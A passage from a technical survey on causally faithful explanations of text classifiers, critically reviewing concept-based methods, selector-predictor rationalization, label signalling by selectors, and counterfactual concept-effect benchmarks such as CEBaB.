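A sufficient explanation can still omit real causes, such as the praise for the soup. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes image masks trained for sufficiency, and the researchers warn against reading them as a full account of the classifier's decision. Training also constrains the visible area to be small. On some medical scans, the large black background satisfied this constraint by itself, an unintended result that made the masks less useful.

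CIMI's causal intervention module is meant to make explanations generalize by requiring them to hold when the rest of the text changes. Training with varied surrounding text could teach an explainer that "excellent lobster" may not lead to a positive prediction after "We had been promised", which it would never learn from isolated highlights alone.

The causal prior module makes learning easier by adding a constraint that helps the explainer choose among possible explanations. A 20-word review has more than a million different sets of words to highlight, and many of them may preserve the prediction. The constraint also adds an assumption about what causes look like, and the explainer will do badly on a model that violates it.

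Wu and colleagues report that CIMI gives better and more generalizable explanations than other methods, and that it helps debug and improve models. Training with two kinds of intervention is a sensible response to the problem in the table. But a highlight can meet both requirements without being necessary, as the lobster phrase does for the classifier that accepts either dish.

### Concepts chosen for their effect

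HI-Concept, introduced in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is trained to find concepts that are closer to being necessary for a model's prediction. It aims to avoid explanations based on features that merely accompany the ones the model uses. In the paper's example, a review calls a film a "hot mess". Because "hot" often occurs with "mess", an explainer might attribute the negative verdict to a weather concept, even though removing that concept would leave the verdict unchanged.

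HI-Concept splits the explained model at one layer, usually the second-to-last. The first part turns the text into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and the second part turns the hidden state into a prediction. HI-Concept learns ten directions in hidden-state space and treats each as a concept. It scores a text on each concept by how well the text's hidden state lines up with that direction, and sets low scores to zero. A small network then estimates the hidden state from the ten scores.

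Training combines four losses:

- The prediction loss makes the rebuilt hidden state lead to the same prediction as the original.
- The auto-encoding loss makes the rebuilt numbers resemble the original ones.
- The regularization loss keeps each concept close to the hidden states of real examples and different from the other concepts.
- The causality loss rewards concepts whose removal changes the output.

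To compute the causality loss, Zhao and colleagues set a concept's score to zero and run the rebuilt hidden state through the second part of the model:

causality loss = − Σ | output with the concept removed − output with the concept present |

The sum runs over training texts and a random set of concepts. The minus sign means larger changes give a lower loss. The paper reports the corresponding average on test texts as the causal concept effect. This differs from the CaCE defined earlier because the absolute value stops opposite changes from cancelling, and because the intervention alters a hidden state without producing a counterfactual text.

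Reconstructing the hidden state conflicts with maximizing the effect of removing concepts, so Zhao and colleagues leave out the causality loss for the first half of training. They then switch it on and freeze everything except the concept directions. They exempt one concept from the causality loss so that it can carry general context, and after training they discard concepts that have almost no effect. Giving the causality loss more weight usually produces larger effects but a less faithful reconstruction.

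The causality loss rewards large effects, whether or not they are accurate. If a classifier relied a little on each of many concepts, the correct explanation would contain many small effects, and the loss would push the explainer away from it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on film reviews (IMDB) and news articles in four topics (AG News). They compared it with several ways of finding concepts, including PCA, which picks the directions in which hidden states vary most, and ConceptSHAP, a similar concept model that does not account for impact. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the percentage of the explained model's predictions that the concepts reproduce. The second is the average change, in percentage points, when one concept is removed.

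| Explained model and texts | ConceptSHAP | PCA | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 95.8 / 0.1 | 96.7 / 0.0 | 93.0 / 9.0 |
| BERT, news | 93.5 / 4.4 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 10.5 |
| Llama 7B, film reviews | 18.8 / 1.6 | 95.2 / 0.0 | 87.9 / 28.7 |
| Llama 7B, news | 17.0 / 2.8 | 85.4 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 27.8 |
| T5, news | 0.0 / 0.0 | 97.4 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 72.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize the rise from 2.8 to 27.8 points for Llama on news. But ConceptSHAP reproduced only 17% of Llama's predictions there, so it barely explained Llama even before any removal, and its accuracy could not fall much.

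The comparison is cleaner for BERT on news, where HI-Concept reproduced 99.9% of the predictions both with and without the causality loss. The average change was 3.0 points without the loss and 10.5 points with it, so the loss does what it was designed to do. When Zhao and colleagues left out the prediction loss, the change rose to 17.4 points, but the concepts reproduced only 68% of the predictions. A large effect from removing concepts therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful, and Zhao and colleagues say that the results of this version cannot be trusted.

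The causality loss also seems to have increased the effects of weak concepts more than those of strong ones. In the same BERT model, HI-Concept's most influential concept had an average effect of 0.130 on the output, compared with 0.134 for ConceptSHAP's. HI-Concept's was easier to interpret, with keywords from political news such as "bush", "eu" and "china", while ConceptSHAP's mixed technology words with "red", "super" and "game".

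Zhao and colleagues tested HI-Concept on synthetic images that each contained some of 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. They made the other shapes occur together with those five to varying degrees. HI-Concept's advantage over ConceptSHAP in the removal test was 3.3 points with no such correlation and 6.2 points with the strongest. However, these scores again measure the effect of removing a concept, which is what HI-Concept trains for. The researchers could have run a stricter test by counting how many of the five causal shapes each method recovered, since they knew which shapes those were.

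### Switching concepts on instead of off

Zhao and colleagues tried a different intervention on the text models, switching off all ten concepts and then switching them back on one by one, starting with the most important. For T5 on news, HI-Concept's top five concepts together reproduced none of the model's predictions. The top six reproduced 50%, and the top seven reproduced 99.5%. With PCA, the top concept alone reproduced 97%.

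In their interpretation, accuracy should rise gradually if every concept has some causal importance, and a method that reaches its maximum accuracy with one concept has found a less causal set. But the T5 curve for HI-Concept is closer to a sudden jump than a gradual rise. A simpler description of the result is that most of HI-Concept's concepts are necessary but even five of them together are not sufficient, while PCA's top concept is sufficient on its own, though none of PCA's concepts is necessary.

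Both methods describe the same hidden states of the same model, so how necessary a concept appears must depend partly on how the explainer divides up those states. The causality loss rewards a division in which the prediction fails whenever one piece is missing. Training apparently produced such a division on T5, since removing one concept out of ten caused an average drop of 72 points. These results do not show that T5 itself needs seven separate concepts to recognize a sports story.

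Part of the collapse may come from unnatural hidden states. The rebuilding network was trained on zero scores for individual concepts, because low scores become zero, but its training may never have included five of these concepts at zero together. The auto-encoding loss is meant to keep altered hidden states meaningful, but it compares only unaltered states with their reconstructions.

The human study is more encouraging, though small. Four doctoral students tried to predict which topic BERT assigned to news articles. Their accuracy was 72.5% without explanations, 68.5% with ConceptSHAP and 80.5% with HI-Concept. If each figure rests on 200 answers, as the design suggests, HI-Concept's improvement over no explanations amounts to 16 answers. The students also saw the same articles in all three conditions, in that order, so practice may have contributed.

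The topic keywords in the explanations are another difficulty, since some of the concepts correspond closely to the news topics. A student who sees sports keywords can guess that BERT predicted "Sports" without learning which words in the article led to that prediction. Asking students to predict what BERT would do after a change to the article would have been a better test of causal understanding.

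### Building the explanation into the language model

HI-Concept has to find concepts in a model whose training never called for any. A team at Guide Labs, an AI company, changed the training of the language model instead. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness through interventions and then design a model to satisfy the definition. They set three conditions for what they call causal faithfulness:

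- Nativeness: the variables that receive credit are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the intervention is of a kind that the model encountered in training.

Agreement requires |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ. Here ℓ is an output token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Δℓ is the measured change in the logit after the intervention, Δ̂ℓ is the change implied by the explanation, and ξ is the tolerance.

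Methods that explain an ordinary model after training can violate these conditions. Probes violate agreement because the model may not use the information they find. Gradients also violate it if a tiny change and a complete deletion have different effects. Replacing words with blanks violates validity if the model never saw blanks in training.

Two more conditions concern the explanation's meaning. Interpretation requires the human-readable description of a variable to be accurate, and coverage requires the explanation to account for at least a stated share of the prediction. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The label would mislead readers even if the variable's numerical contribution were exactly right.

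Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, a concept layer expresses the hidden state as a sum of known concepts and a remainder, so each logit is also a sum:

logit = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

Suppose the logit of some word is 4.0, of which food contributes 2.1, service 0.3, a polite tone 0.4 and the remainder 1.2. According to the explanation, setting the contribution of service to zero should lower the logit by 0.3, and the new logit is 3.7. Agreement is exact (ξ = 0) because the intervention removes one term from a sum. This is an advantage over HI-Concept, whose effects pass through a separate reconstruction of the hidden state. But the guarantee covers only the final step. The explanation does not show how the rest of the network identified a review as being about food, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim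 to explain the whole model.

The concepts get their meaning from a system called Atlas, which divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used a Mistral language model to tag each one. Atlas grouped the roughly 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text. During training, additional losses keep the concept variables aligned with these labels and prevent the remainder from making up most of the sum. Without such a penalty, the sum would still be exact, but the remainder could account for almost all of it.

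A different part of the training makes interventions on words valid. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, is masked. Replacing a word with the mask symbol at test time therefore gives an input like those used in training, which answers the objection that deletion tests produce unnatural inputs.

Masking is also ambiguous, because a model that has learned to fill gaps may infer much of what a mask hides. If a review complains about cold soup and a long wait, the model can probably infer that a masked "rude" before "waiter" is unflattering. Masking the word then measures the effect of its absence, which may be small even if the model relies heavily on such words when they are present. Changing "rude" to "friendly" could have a much larger effect.

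The agreement condition is also easier to meet for single words than it looks. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as the measured change in the logit when a mask replaces that word, so the score matches that measurement by definition. Masking groups of words would be a real test of agreement. For the classifier that accepts praise of either dish, masking the lobster or the soup alone changes nothing. The sum of the two scores therefore predicts no change when both are masked, but masking both lowers the rating by two stars.

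Madsen and colleagues' measurements mainly address a different concern, that interpretability makes models worse. They trained four families of models, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept layer made the models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B, whose concept layer accounts for 4% of its parameters, scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

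They also report that four measures of interpretability improved with computing power. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately, separated known concepts from the remainder more cleanly, relied more on the concepts for their predictions, and matched human-readable labels more closely. These results are good evidence on coverage and some evidence on interpretation, but none of the measures compares predicted effects with measured ones.

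### Do the explanations survive other interventions?

A direct test would train an explainer on one kind of intervention and score it on another. HI-Concept's switching test comes closest. Training rewarded concepts whose individual removal had a large effect, but small groups of the resulting concepts did badly at reproducing T5's predictions. This result covers only one method and one model, and the same network had to rebuild the hidden states in both tests. Even so, it shows that a causal loss does not automatically produce explanations that hold for interventions in general.

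Editing the text differs more from the training setup. Zhao and colleagues can map a concept back to highlighted words, but they measure its effect by changing the rebuilt hidden state. Deleting the highlighted words from the article would change the hidden state differently and could alter all ten concept scores at once. The concept could turn out to matter much less, or BERT could get the same information from other words.

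Steerling-8B has the same gap despite its exact sums. Setting the contribution of service to zero leaves the contribution of food at 2.1. Removing the waiter from the review makes the entire network process a new text, so the contributions of food, tone and the remainder can all change. Both interventions may be valid, since the model has seen plenty of reviews that never mention waiters, but an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of editing the concept layer may not predict the effect of editing the text.

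Training on several kinds of intervention, as CIMI does, is more promising than perfecting the explainer on one, but it does not establish how well the explainer works on kinds it has not seen. A more demanding approach is to train the explainer to predict the model's whole output after a specified change, as *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) does with changes to concepts. Exaggerating an effect then does not reduce the loss, because the loss penalizes overestimates as well as underestimates.

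## Selecting the words that cause the label

Steerling-8B builds its explanation into the model as concepts, while an older design uses highlighted words. A selector reads the whole text and picks the words to highlight, called the rationale, and a predictor then classifies the text from the rationale alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced this design in 2016 as Rationalizing Neural Predictions (RNP). Dai and Goebel (2026) still use it in *Learn from A Rationalist*, where they describe it as interpretable by design and train small selector-predictor models to imitate the highlights and predictions of a stronger one.

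### The usual training objective

The selector gives every word a 1 (keep) or a 0 (hide), and the kept words form the rationale Z. Training maximizes the mutual information between the rationale and the label Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. The data fix H(Y), so the two networks can reduce only H(Y | Z). In practice they minimize cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the predictor gives the correct label a low probability. One penalty keeps the share of selected words near a target such as 10%, and another discourages selecting scattered words.

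This objective can favour words that only accompany the cause. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, give an example with beer reviews, where the task is to predict whether the drinker liked the smell. Good brands tend to make beer that both smells and tastes good, so the brand is a confounder. Suppose that half of the beers come from a good brand. Reviews praise the smell of 90% of its beers and the taste of 90%, against 10% each for other brands. The label agrees with the comments on smell 90% of the time. If a review praises the taste, then:

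- the brand is good with probability 0.9
- the review praises the smell with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- the label is positive with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

A selector that picks only comments on taste therefore gives the predictor 75.6% accuracy, although taste plays no part in the label.

Comments on smell would give 90%, so the objective favours the right words in this example. They carry 0.53 bits of information about the label, while comments on taste carry 0.20 and irrelevant words carry none. But training can still miss them. A selector that starts with irrelevant words can improve by moving towards either smell or taste. If it moves towards taste, the predictor learns to use comments on taste, and comments on smell then look less useful than they are. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyses this trap and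 calls it "interlocking". Even without interlocking, the objective can hardly separate two aspects that nearly always agree.

The selector can also stop before it has picked all the words that support the label. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, give the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so the selector gains almost nothing by adding the other.

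### Rewarding words that are necessary and sufficient

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, added a causal term to the objective. They treat the selection as the cause and the label as the effect, with the text held fixed. Write Y(z) for the label that would result from setting the selection to z. For a text x with label y, they define:

- probability of sufficiency = P(Y(z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y, X = x)
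- probability of necessity = P(Y(not z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y, X = x)
- probability of necessity and sufficiency = P(Y(z) = y and Y(not z) ≠ y | X = x)

In these definitions, Z is the selection itself. Sufficiency is whether selecting z would have produced the label y in cases where both the selection and the label were different. Necessity is whether another selection would have changed the label in cases where the selection was z and the label was y.

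A rationale of r words has 2^r − 1 alternatives, too many to try, so Zhang and colleagues flip the selection of one word at a time and hold the rest fixed. The conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency (CPNS) for word j is the probability that the label is y with word j selected and would not be y without it. A rationale's score is the geometric mean of its words' CPNS values, because a product would shrink as rationales grew longer.

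Nobody can observe both labels for the same text, so estimating CPNS requires assumptions:

- Consistency: the label observed under a selection is the label that setting this selection would produce.
- Ignorability: once we know the text, nothing else influences both the selection and the label.
- Monotonicity: dropping a selected word never turns a wrong label into the right one.

Under all three, CPNS is a simple difference:

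CPNSⱼ = P(y | rationale) − P(y | rationale without word j)

Suppose the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 with the full rationale and 0.60 without "hoppy". The CPNS of "hoppy" is then 0.30. Monotonicity can easily fail, for example when the dropped word is a misleading one. Without it, we know only that the value lies between 0.30 and 0.40, since the label is wrong without the word only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use the lower bound, and set it to zero when the difference is negative. The training loss is:

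loss = prediction loss + λ × length penalty − μ × average of log(CPNSⱼ + 1)

Each word requires another run of the predictor, so the average covers only a random sample of the selected words.

The estimator is much weaker than the definition because it is in effect a deletion score for one word inside the rationale, and both probabilities come from the predictor being trained. If that predictor has learned to rely on comments about taste, dropping "grapefruit" from the rationale lowers its confidence, so "grapefruit" gets a high score. In a simulation with three numerical features, one of them a noisy copy of a real cause, the true pair of causes got the highest CPNS. But Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate model to each candidate set, so no predictor had adapted to a selector's poor choices.

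They tested the method on short beer reviews with BERT as both selector and predictor, comparing it with RNP and four later variants. Each model highlighted 10% of the words. The highlights were compared with words that people had marked and scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of highlighted words that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the model highlighted). The method scored higher than VIB, a baseline that serves as the same model without the causal term, with an F1 of 28.0 against 26.8 for appearance, 39.0 against 30.1 for aroma, and 26.5 against 23.6 for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The other baselines also scored lower than the method, but Zhang and colleagues later found that one of them, FR, did relatively well with a lower learning rate or fewer training rounds. The reviews came from a cleaned subset of the data, which probably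 contained fewer of the correlations that the method is meant to resist.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted a correlation by starting the training reviews with a comma or a full stop that matched the label 80% of the time. Their method highlighted 37.9% of the planted marks on aroma and 3.0% on palate, compared with 97.6% and 23.2% without the causal term. The term clearly helps, though an earlier causal method did nearly as well on aroma. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), which looks for words whose relation to the label stays the same across different parts of the data, highlighted 40.3% on aroma and 7.2% on palate.

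### Selecting words that make the rest uninformative

The 2023 method of Liu and colleagues is based on d-separation, a property of causal graphs. In the graph brand → smell → label, where "smell" stands for the comments on smell, brand and label are correlated. But among reviews with the same comments on smell, knowing the brand doesn't help further in predicting the label, because conditioning on smell blocks the path between them. Similarly, in a fork such as taste ← brand → smell, conditioning on brand blocks the path between taste and smell.

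By contrast, a collider, where two arrows meet, blocks a path until we condition on it. In smell → overall score ← taste, the collider is the score. Among beers with the same score, a better taste suggests a worse smell. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them.

In the beer example, the full path is taste ← brand → smell → label. If the selector picks smell, the words about taste add no information about the label, because the label is positive in 90% of the reviews that praise the smell, whatever they say about taste. If it picks taste, the unselected words still matter, because among reviews that praise the taste, the label is positive in 90% of those that also praise the smell and in 10% of the others. Liu and colleagues prove that a selection contains all direct causes of the label exactly when it d-separates the label from the rest of the text,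 provided that the label does not influence the text.

They call the resulting rule the minimum conditional dependence criterion (MCD). It requires the label's probability given the rationale to equal its probability given the whole text. In training, they measure the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical:

- The predictor minimizes its cross-entropy on the rationale plus its cross-entropy on the full text.
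- The selector minimizes KL(prediction from full text ‖ prediction from rationale) plus the penalties for length and scatter.

The whole text would satisfy the criterion too, so only the length penalty keeps non-causes out.

With exact probabilities, MCD and mutual information rank selections identically, although Liu and colleagues present MCD as an alternative. The average divergence equals H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X), and the second term does not depend on the selection. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) derive the same equivalence in *Hide&Seek*. In the beer example, the divergence is 0.53 bits for irrelevant words, 0.33 for taste and 0 for smell, so a selector can still lower it by moving from irrelevant words to taste. Any advantage of MCD must come from how it trains the networks. It also trains the predictor on full texts, and it trains the selector to match the full-text prediction instead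 of the label.

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, removes the selector's incentive to move towards taste. Its method, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), uses only the text that remains after removing the rationale. It trains the selector to make the prediction from this text differ as much as possible from the full-text prediction. Removing comments on taste doesn't change the prediction as long as the comments on smell remain, so taste scores no higher than irrelevant words. Like other deletion scores, MRD can miss a cause that the text states twice.

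These are the F1 scores with about 10% of the words selected from the original beer reviews, where the aspects are strongly correlated. All the models are small recurrent networks.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, as reported in 2023 | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| RNP, as reported in 2024 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| Best other baseline in 2023 | 54.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| MCD (2023) | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
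| MRD (2024) | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

The 2023 paper emphasizes its largest gain over the best earlier method, 13.7 points on aroma, but it took its RNP figures from another paper. In the 2024 paper's figures, plain RNP came within 4 points of MCD on appearance and within 1 point on palate. RNP's average on aroma was low, but its standard deviation across five runs was 21.7 points. Much of the apparent progress on this benchmark may therefore come from better tuning. MCD still beat RNP in all nine beer comparisons in the 2024 paper, and it seems more stable.

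The comparisons are harder to trust with larger models. With BERT, MRD scored 54.6 on appearance, with a standard deviation of 8.8, against 39.0 for the method of Zhang and colleagues. The MCD paper warns that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to tuning, and recommends testing such ideas on small models until someone understands why.

### Signalling through the selection

Researchers often describe selector-predictor models as faithful by construction. According to the MCD paper, the design guarantees that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, so researchers can concentrate on plausibility.

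The guarantee holds only for the predictor. The selector receives the whole text, and its choice of words can carry information that the words themselves do not. Suppose it highlights a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The predictor can then classify perfectly from punctuation. If someone changes an unhighlighted sentence from praise to criticism, the selector highlights a comma instead and the prediction flips. The model being explained includes both networks, so its output depends on words that the explanation leaves out.

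In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, a popular selector-predictor method, to recognize handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it reached 96% accuracy. One pixel contains almost no information about the digit, but the selector can encode its own prediction in the pixel's position. They also proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under the usual objective never selects more than one feature.

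Signalling can also let the selector leave out a real cause while selecting other relevant features. Ellinson and colleagues imagine a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate when it is cold, and on coffee and iced drinks when it is warm. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a hidden temperature means warm weather. The explanations for those days then leave out temperature, although it always affects profit.

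A model can classify accurately and still have this problem. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues started training from selectors that already signalled the label to varying degrees. At the strongest setting, RNP classified 87.6% of the beer reviews correctly, but its F1 against human highlights was only 8.8. MCD's F1 was 63.1, probably because its predictor also had to read full texts. This is good evidence that MCD is robust to such selectors, but it isn't a guarantee, since a signalling selector can also make the predictions from the selected words and the full text match.

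Selectors may create false signals even in data that contain none. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a selector choose 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that the selection had made meaningless patterns predictive. Memorization probably explains part of the 95%, because the predictor generalized poorly to new reviews.

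For more direct evidence, they trained an attacker, a second selector trained to select words that make the predictor give the wrong label. It succeeded very often against RNP, though some of those successes may have come from real criticism in mixed reviews. They then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's selections, which reduced the attacker's success rate to about 50%. F1 rose in all nine comparisons with RNP on beer reviews, by up to 9.0 points, but each comparison used only a single run.

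A stricter remedy is to stop the predictor from adapting to the selector. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) says that the visible words should support the same prediction whether the selector chose them or they were picked at random. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on randomly masked inputs, then tests it on the words the selector chose. If the selector was signalling, this predictor's accuracy drops sharply. Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks before training the selector. CIMI similarly avoids the problem by explaining a fixed classifier.

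However, a predictor trained on random masks has to handle an enormous number of possible selections. To avoid this, *Hide&Seek* trains both networks together, but it replaces hidden features with random values drawn from the data so that no single value marks a feature as hidden. Ellinson and colleagues found no signalling in their experiments on tables, images and gene measurements. Text would be harder because random replacement words would often turn a sentence into obvious nonsense, and a predictor might learn to recognize them.

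### Causes of the label and causes of the prediction

Even without signalling, these methods look for the causes of the label in the data, whereas faithfulness concerns the causes of a model's prediction. The two can differ, as they do for the food-only restaurant classifier. The papers on MRD and on the attacker both say that they aim to explain how a text relates to its label, "rather than explaining the output of a specific model". By contrast, *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines sufficiency and necessity for a fixed, trained predictor whose inputs the experimenter changes.

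In movie reviews, a word pattern can be strongly associated with the label but have little effect on a classifier's prediction. *UNMASK* (2026) found patterns with this strong association, such as positive and negative adjectives, and tested whether classifiers relied on them. None of the eight patterns tested on IMDB or the five tested on SST-2 passed. The predicted probability changed by an average of 0.67 percentage points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. *UNMASK* concludes that the models had learned to ignore these patterns, but redundancy seems at least as likely, because a review that contains one enthusiastic adjective usually contains others.

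The two questions are closer for a selector-predictor model, because training changes what the model uses. If MCD succeeds, the classifier judges smell from comments on smell. MCD is therefore useful for building a better classifier, but it cannot explain one that is already in use.

The F1 scores don't settle either question. Liu and colleagues treat overlap with human highlights as a measure of causality, arguing that annotators assign the label by reading the causal words. But the beer labels come from the drinkers' own scores. A drinker smelled the beer, formed an opinion, and then expressed it in both a score and a comment, so the comment isn't clearly a cause of the score. A drinker who had already decided the beer was bad may also have described everything about it harshly, which would violate the assumption that the label doesn't influence the text.

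F1 measures plausibility. A high score does not rule out signalling, because a selector could highlight the right sentence and encode the label by including or omitting its final full stop. A direct test of faithfulness would edit the words outside the highlights, run both networks again, and check whether the prediction changes.

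## Measuring the effect of a concept by changing it in the text

Researchers can measure how a concept, such as service in a restaurant review, affects a classifier by comparing its outputs on two versions of the text that differ only in that concept. Highlighting words explains this effect poorly, because a diner can convey good or bad service in almost any wording. To test an explainer, researchers give it only the first version and compare its estimate of the effect with the measured one.

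### From two outputs to an error score

Let f(x) be the classifier's output for review x, here a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating. The concept C changes from c to c′, and ε stands for everything else about the diner and the visit. The individual and average concept effects are:

- ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), ε] − f(x)
- CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

In practice, researchers estimate the ICaCE from one edited review x′ as f(x′) − f(x), and the CaCE as the average of these differences. Here are invented outputs for the lobster review, before and after an edit that makes the waiter friendly.

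| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Friendly waiter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ICaCE | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The expected rating rises from 2.5 to 3.7 stars, but the ICaCE is the whole bottom row.

The ICaCE error is the distance between the measured effect and the explainer's estimate, averaged over many edited pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances, which treat each effect as an arrow in five dimensions:

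- L2 distance is the length of the gap between the two arrows.
- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths.
- Norm difference is the difference between their lengths, so it ignores their directions.

Suppose an explainer halves every number in the bottom row. Its L2 distance is 0.2, its cosine distance is 0 and its norm difference is 0.2. If it instead keeps the size of every number but reverses the signs, its L2 distance is 0.8, its cosine distance is 2 (the worst possible) and its norm difference is 0 (the best possible). The norm difference therefore misses that the explainer has friendly service lowering the rating.

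### Human edits in CEBaB

To measure these effects on real text, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited what the reviews said about food, service, ambiance or noise to make it positive or negative, or removed any mention of it, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the change the editor was asked to make.

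Human edits are still noisy. In 176 cases, two edits of the same original had the same goal. Most of these pairs differed by at most one star in overall rating, but one star is larger than the average effect of some concepts.

The table shows, in stars, the average effect of changing each concept from negative to positive. The first column of figures is for a BERT classifier and the second is for human raters. BERT's training data contained only one text from each family of edits, so that the model couldn't learn the effects by comparing versions of the same review.

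| Concept | Effect on BERT's rating | Effect on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

BERT puts the concepts in the right order but responds to service about 45% more strongly than people do, so a faithful explanation of BERT should give 1.42 as the effect of service. Abraham and colleagues nonetheless conclude that BERT has captured the real effects.

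They tested six explainers:

- Conditional expectation is the comparison of averages that wrongly credited service with 1.2 stars in the 100 invented reviews.
- S-Learner fits a logistic regression from concept labels to the classifier's output, then changes one label.
- TCAV finds a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a concept and measures how sensitive the output is to movement along it.
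- ConceptSHAP divides credit among concepts using Shapley values.
- INLP erases a concept from the hidden states with repeated linear probes, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT.
- CausaLM trains a second version of the language model whose representation lacks the concept.

Their baseline, Approx, predicts the four concept labels of a review and looks for another real review with the same labels except for the one that should change. It then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. In the main experiment on BERT, only INLP and S-Learner matched this baseline on any of the three distances.

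The comparison was somewhat uneven. Approx and S-Learner had access to the predicted labels and the concept's new value, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM had access to neither. INLP and CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, so they are poorly suited to a change from rude to friendly.

The Approx baseline compares reviews that agree on the other three concepts. Abraham and colleagues list it as having no control for confounders, but Gat and colleagues point out that this comparison controls for exactly the concepts that need controlling. The baseline's success is therefore evidence for causal adjustment, and counts mainly against explainers that leave it out.

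### What to hold fixed in a rewrite

The first of Gat and colleagues' two methods uses ChatGPT instead of a human to edit the text, then takes the difference between the classifier's outputs on the original and edited versions. Researchers also use such edits to check the reasons language models give for their own outputs.

The causal graph determines which other concepts the prompt must hold fixed. A back-door path connects the changed concept to the output but starts with an arrow into the concept, as in service ← diner's situation → food → text → output. The fixed concepts must meet the back-door criterion, which means that they block every such path and include nothing that the changed concept affects. When service changes in a restaurant review, these are food, ambiance and noise. They exclude the diner's star rating, which is a collider like the overall score in the beer example.

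Mediators need a decision about which effect to measure. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who describes a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste to an online doctor. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and a bad cough can also cause a sore throat. If the cough becomes milder:

- For the direct effect, the prompt holds both the loss of taste and the sore throat fixed.
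- For the total effect, it holds only the loss of taste fixed and mentions that the cough could affect the throat.

GPT-4 followed the first instruction correctly. Given the second, it left the sore throat nearly unchanged in one rewrite and made it milder in another. Both outcomes are possible, but estimating the total effect correctly requires generating them in the right proportions. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's rewrites may not reflect how often a milder cough eases the throat. They suggest generating several rewrites and perhaps weighting them by their probability.

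Rewriting is slow. ChatGPT took about 2.5 seconds for one review and 245 seconds for a hundred. Rewriting also costs money for every explanation and may require sending private texts to an outside company.

### Finding a match instead

Gat and colleagues' second method avoids these costs by searching a pool of existing reviews, as Approx does. A review with the same labels can still differ in length and style, so they trained an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers (its embedding), to place good matches close together. A separate encoder handles each concept. For the lobster review and a change to friendly service, the training examples come from four sets:

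- Counterfactuals are ChatGPT's rewrites with a friendly waiter.
- Matches are real reviews with good service and the same values for food, ambiance and noise.
- Wrong counterfactuals are rewrites that change something else, such as the decor.
- Wrong matches are real reviews that differ in food, ambiance or noise.

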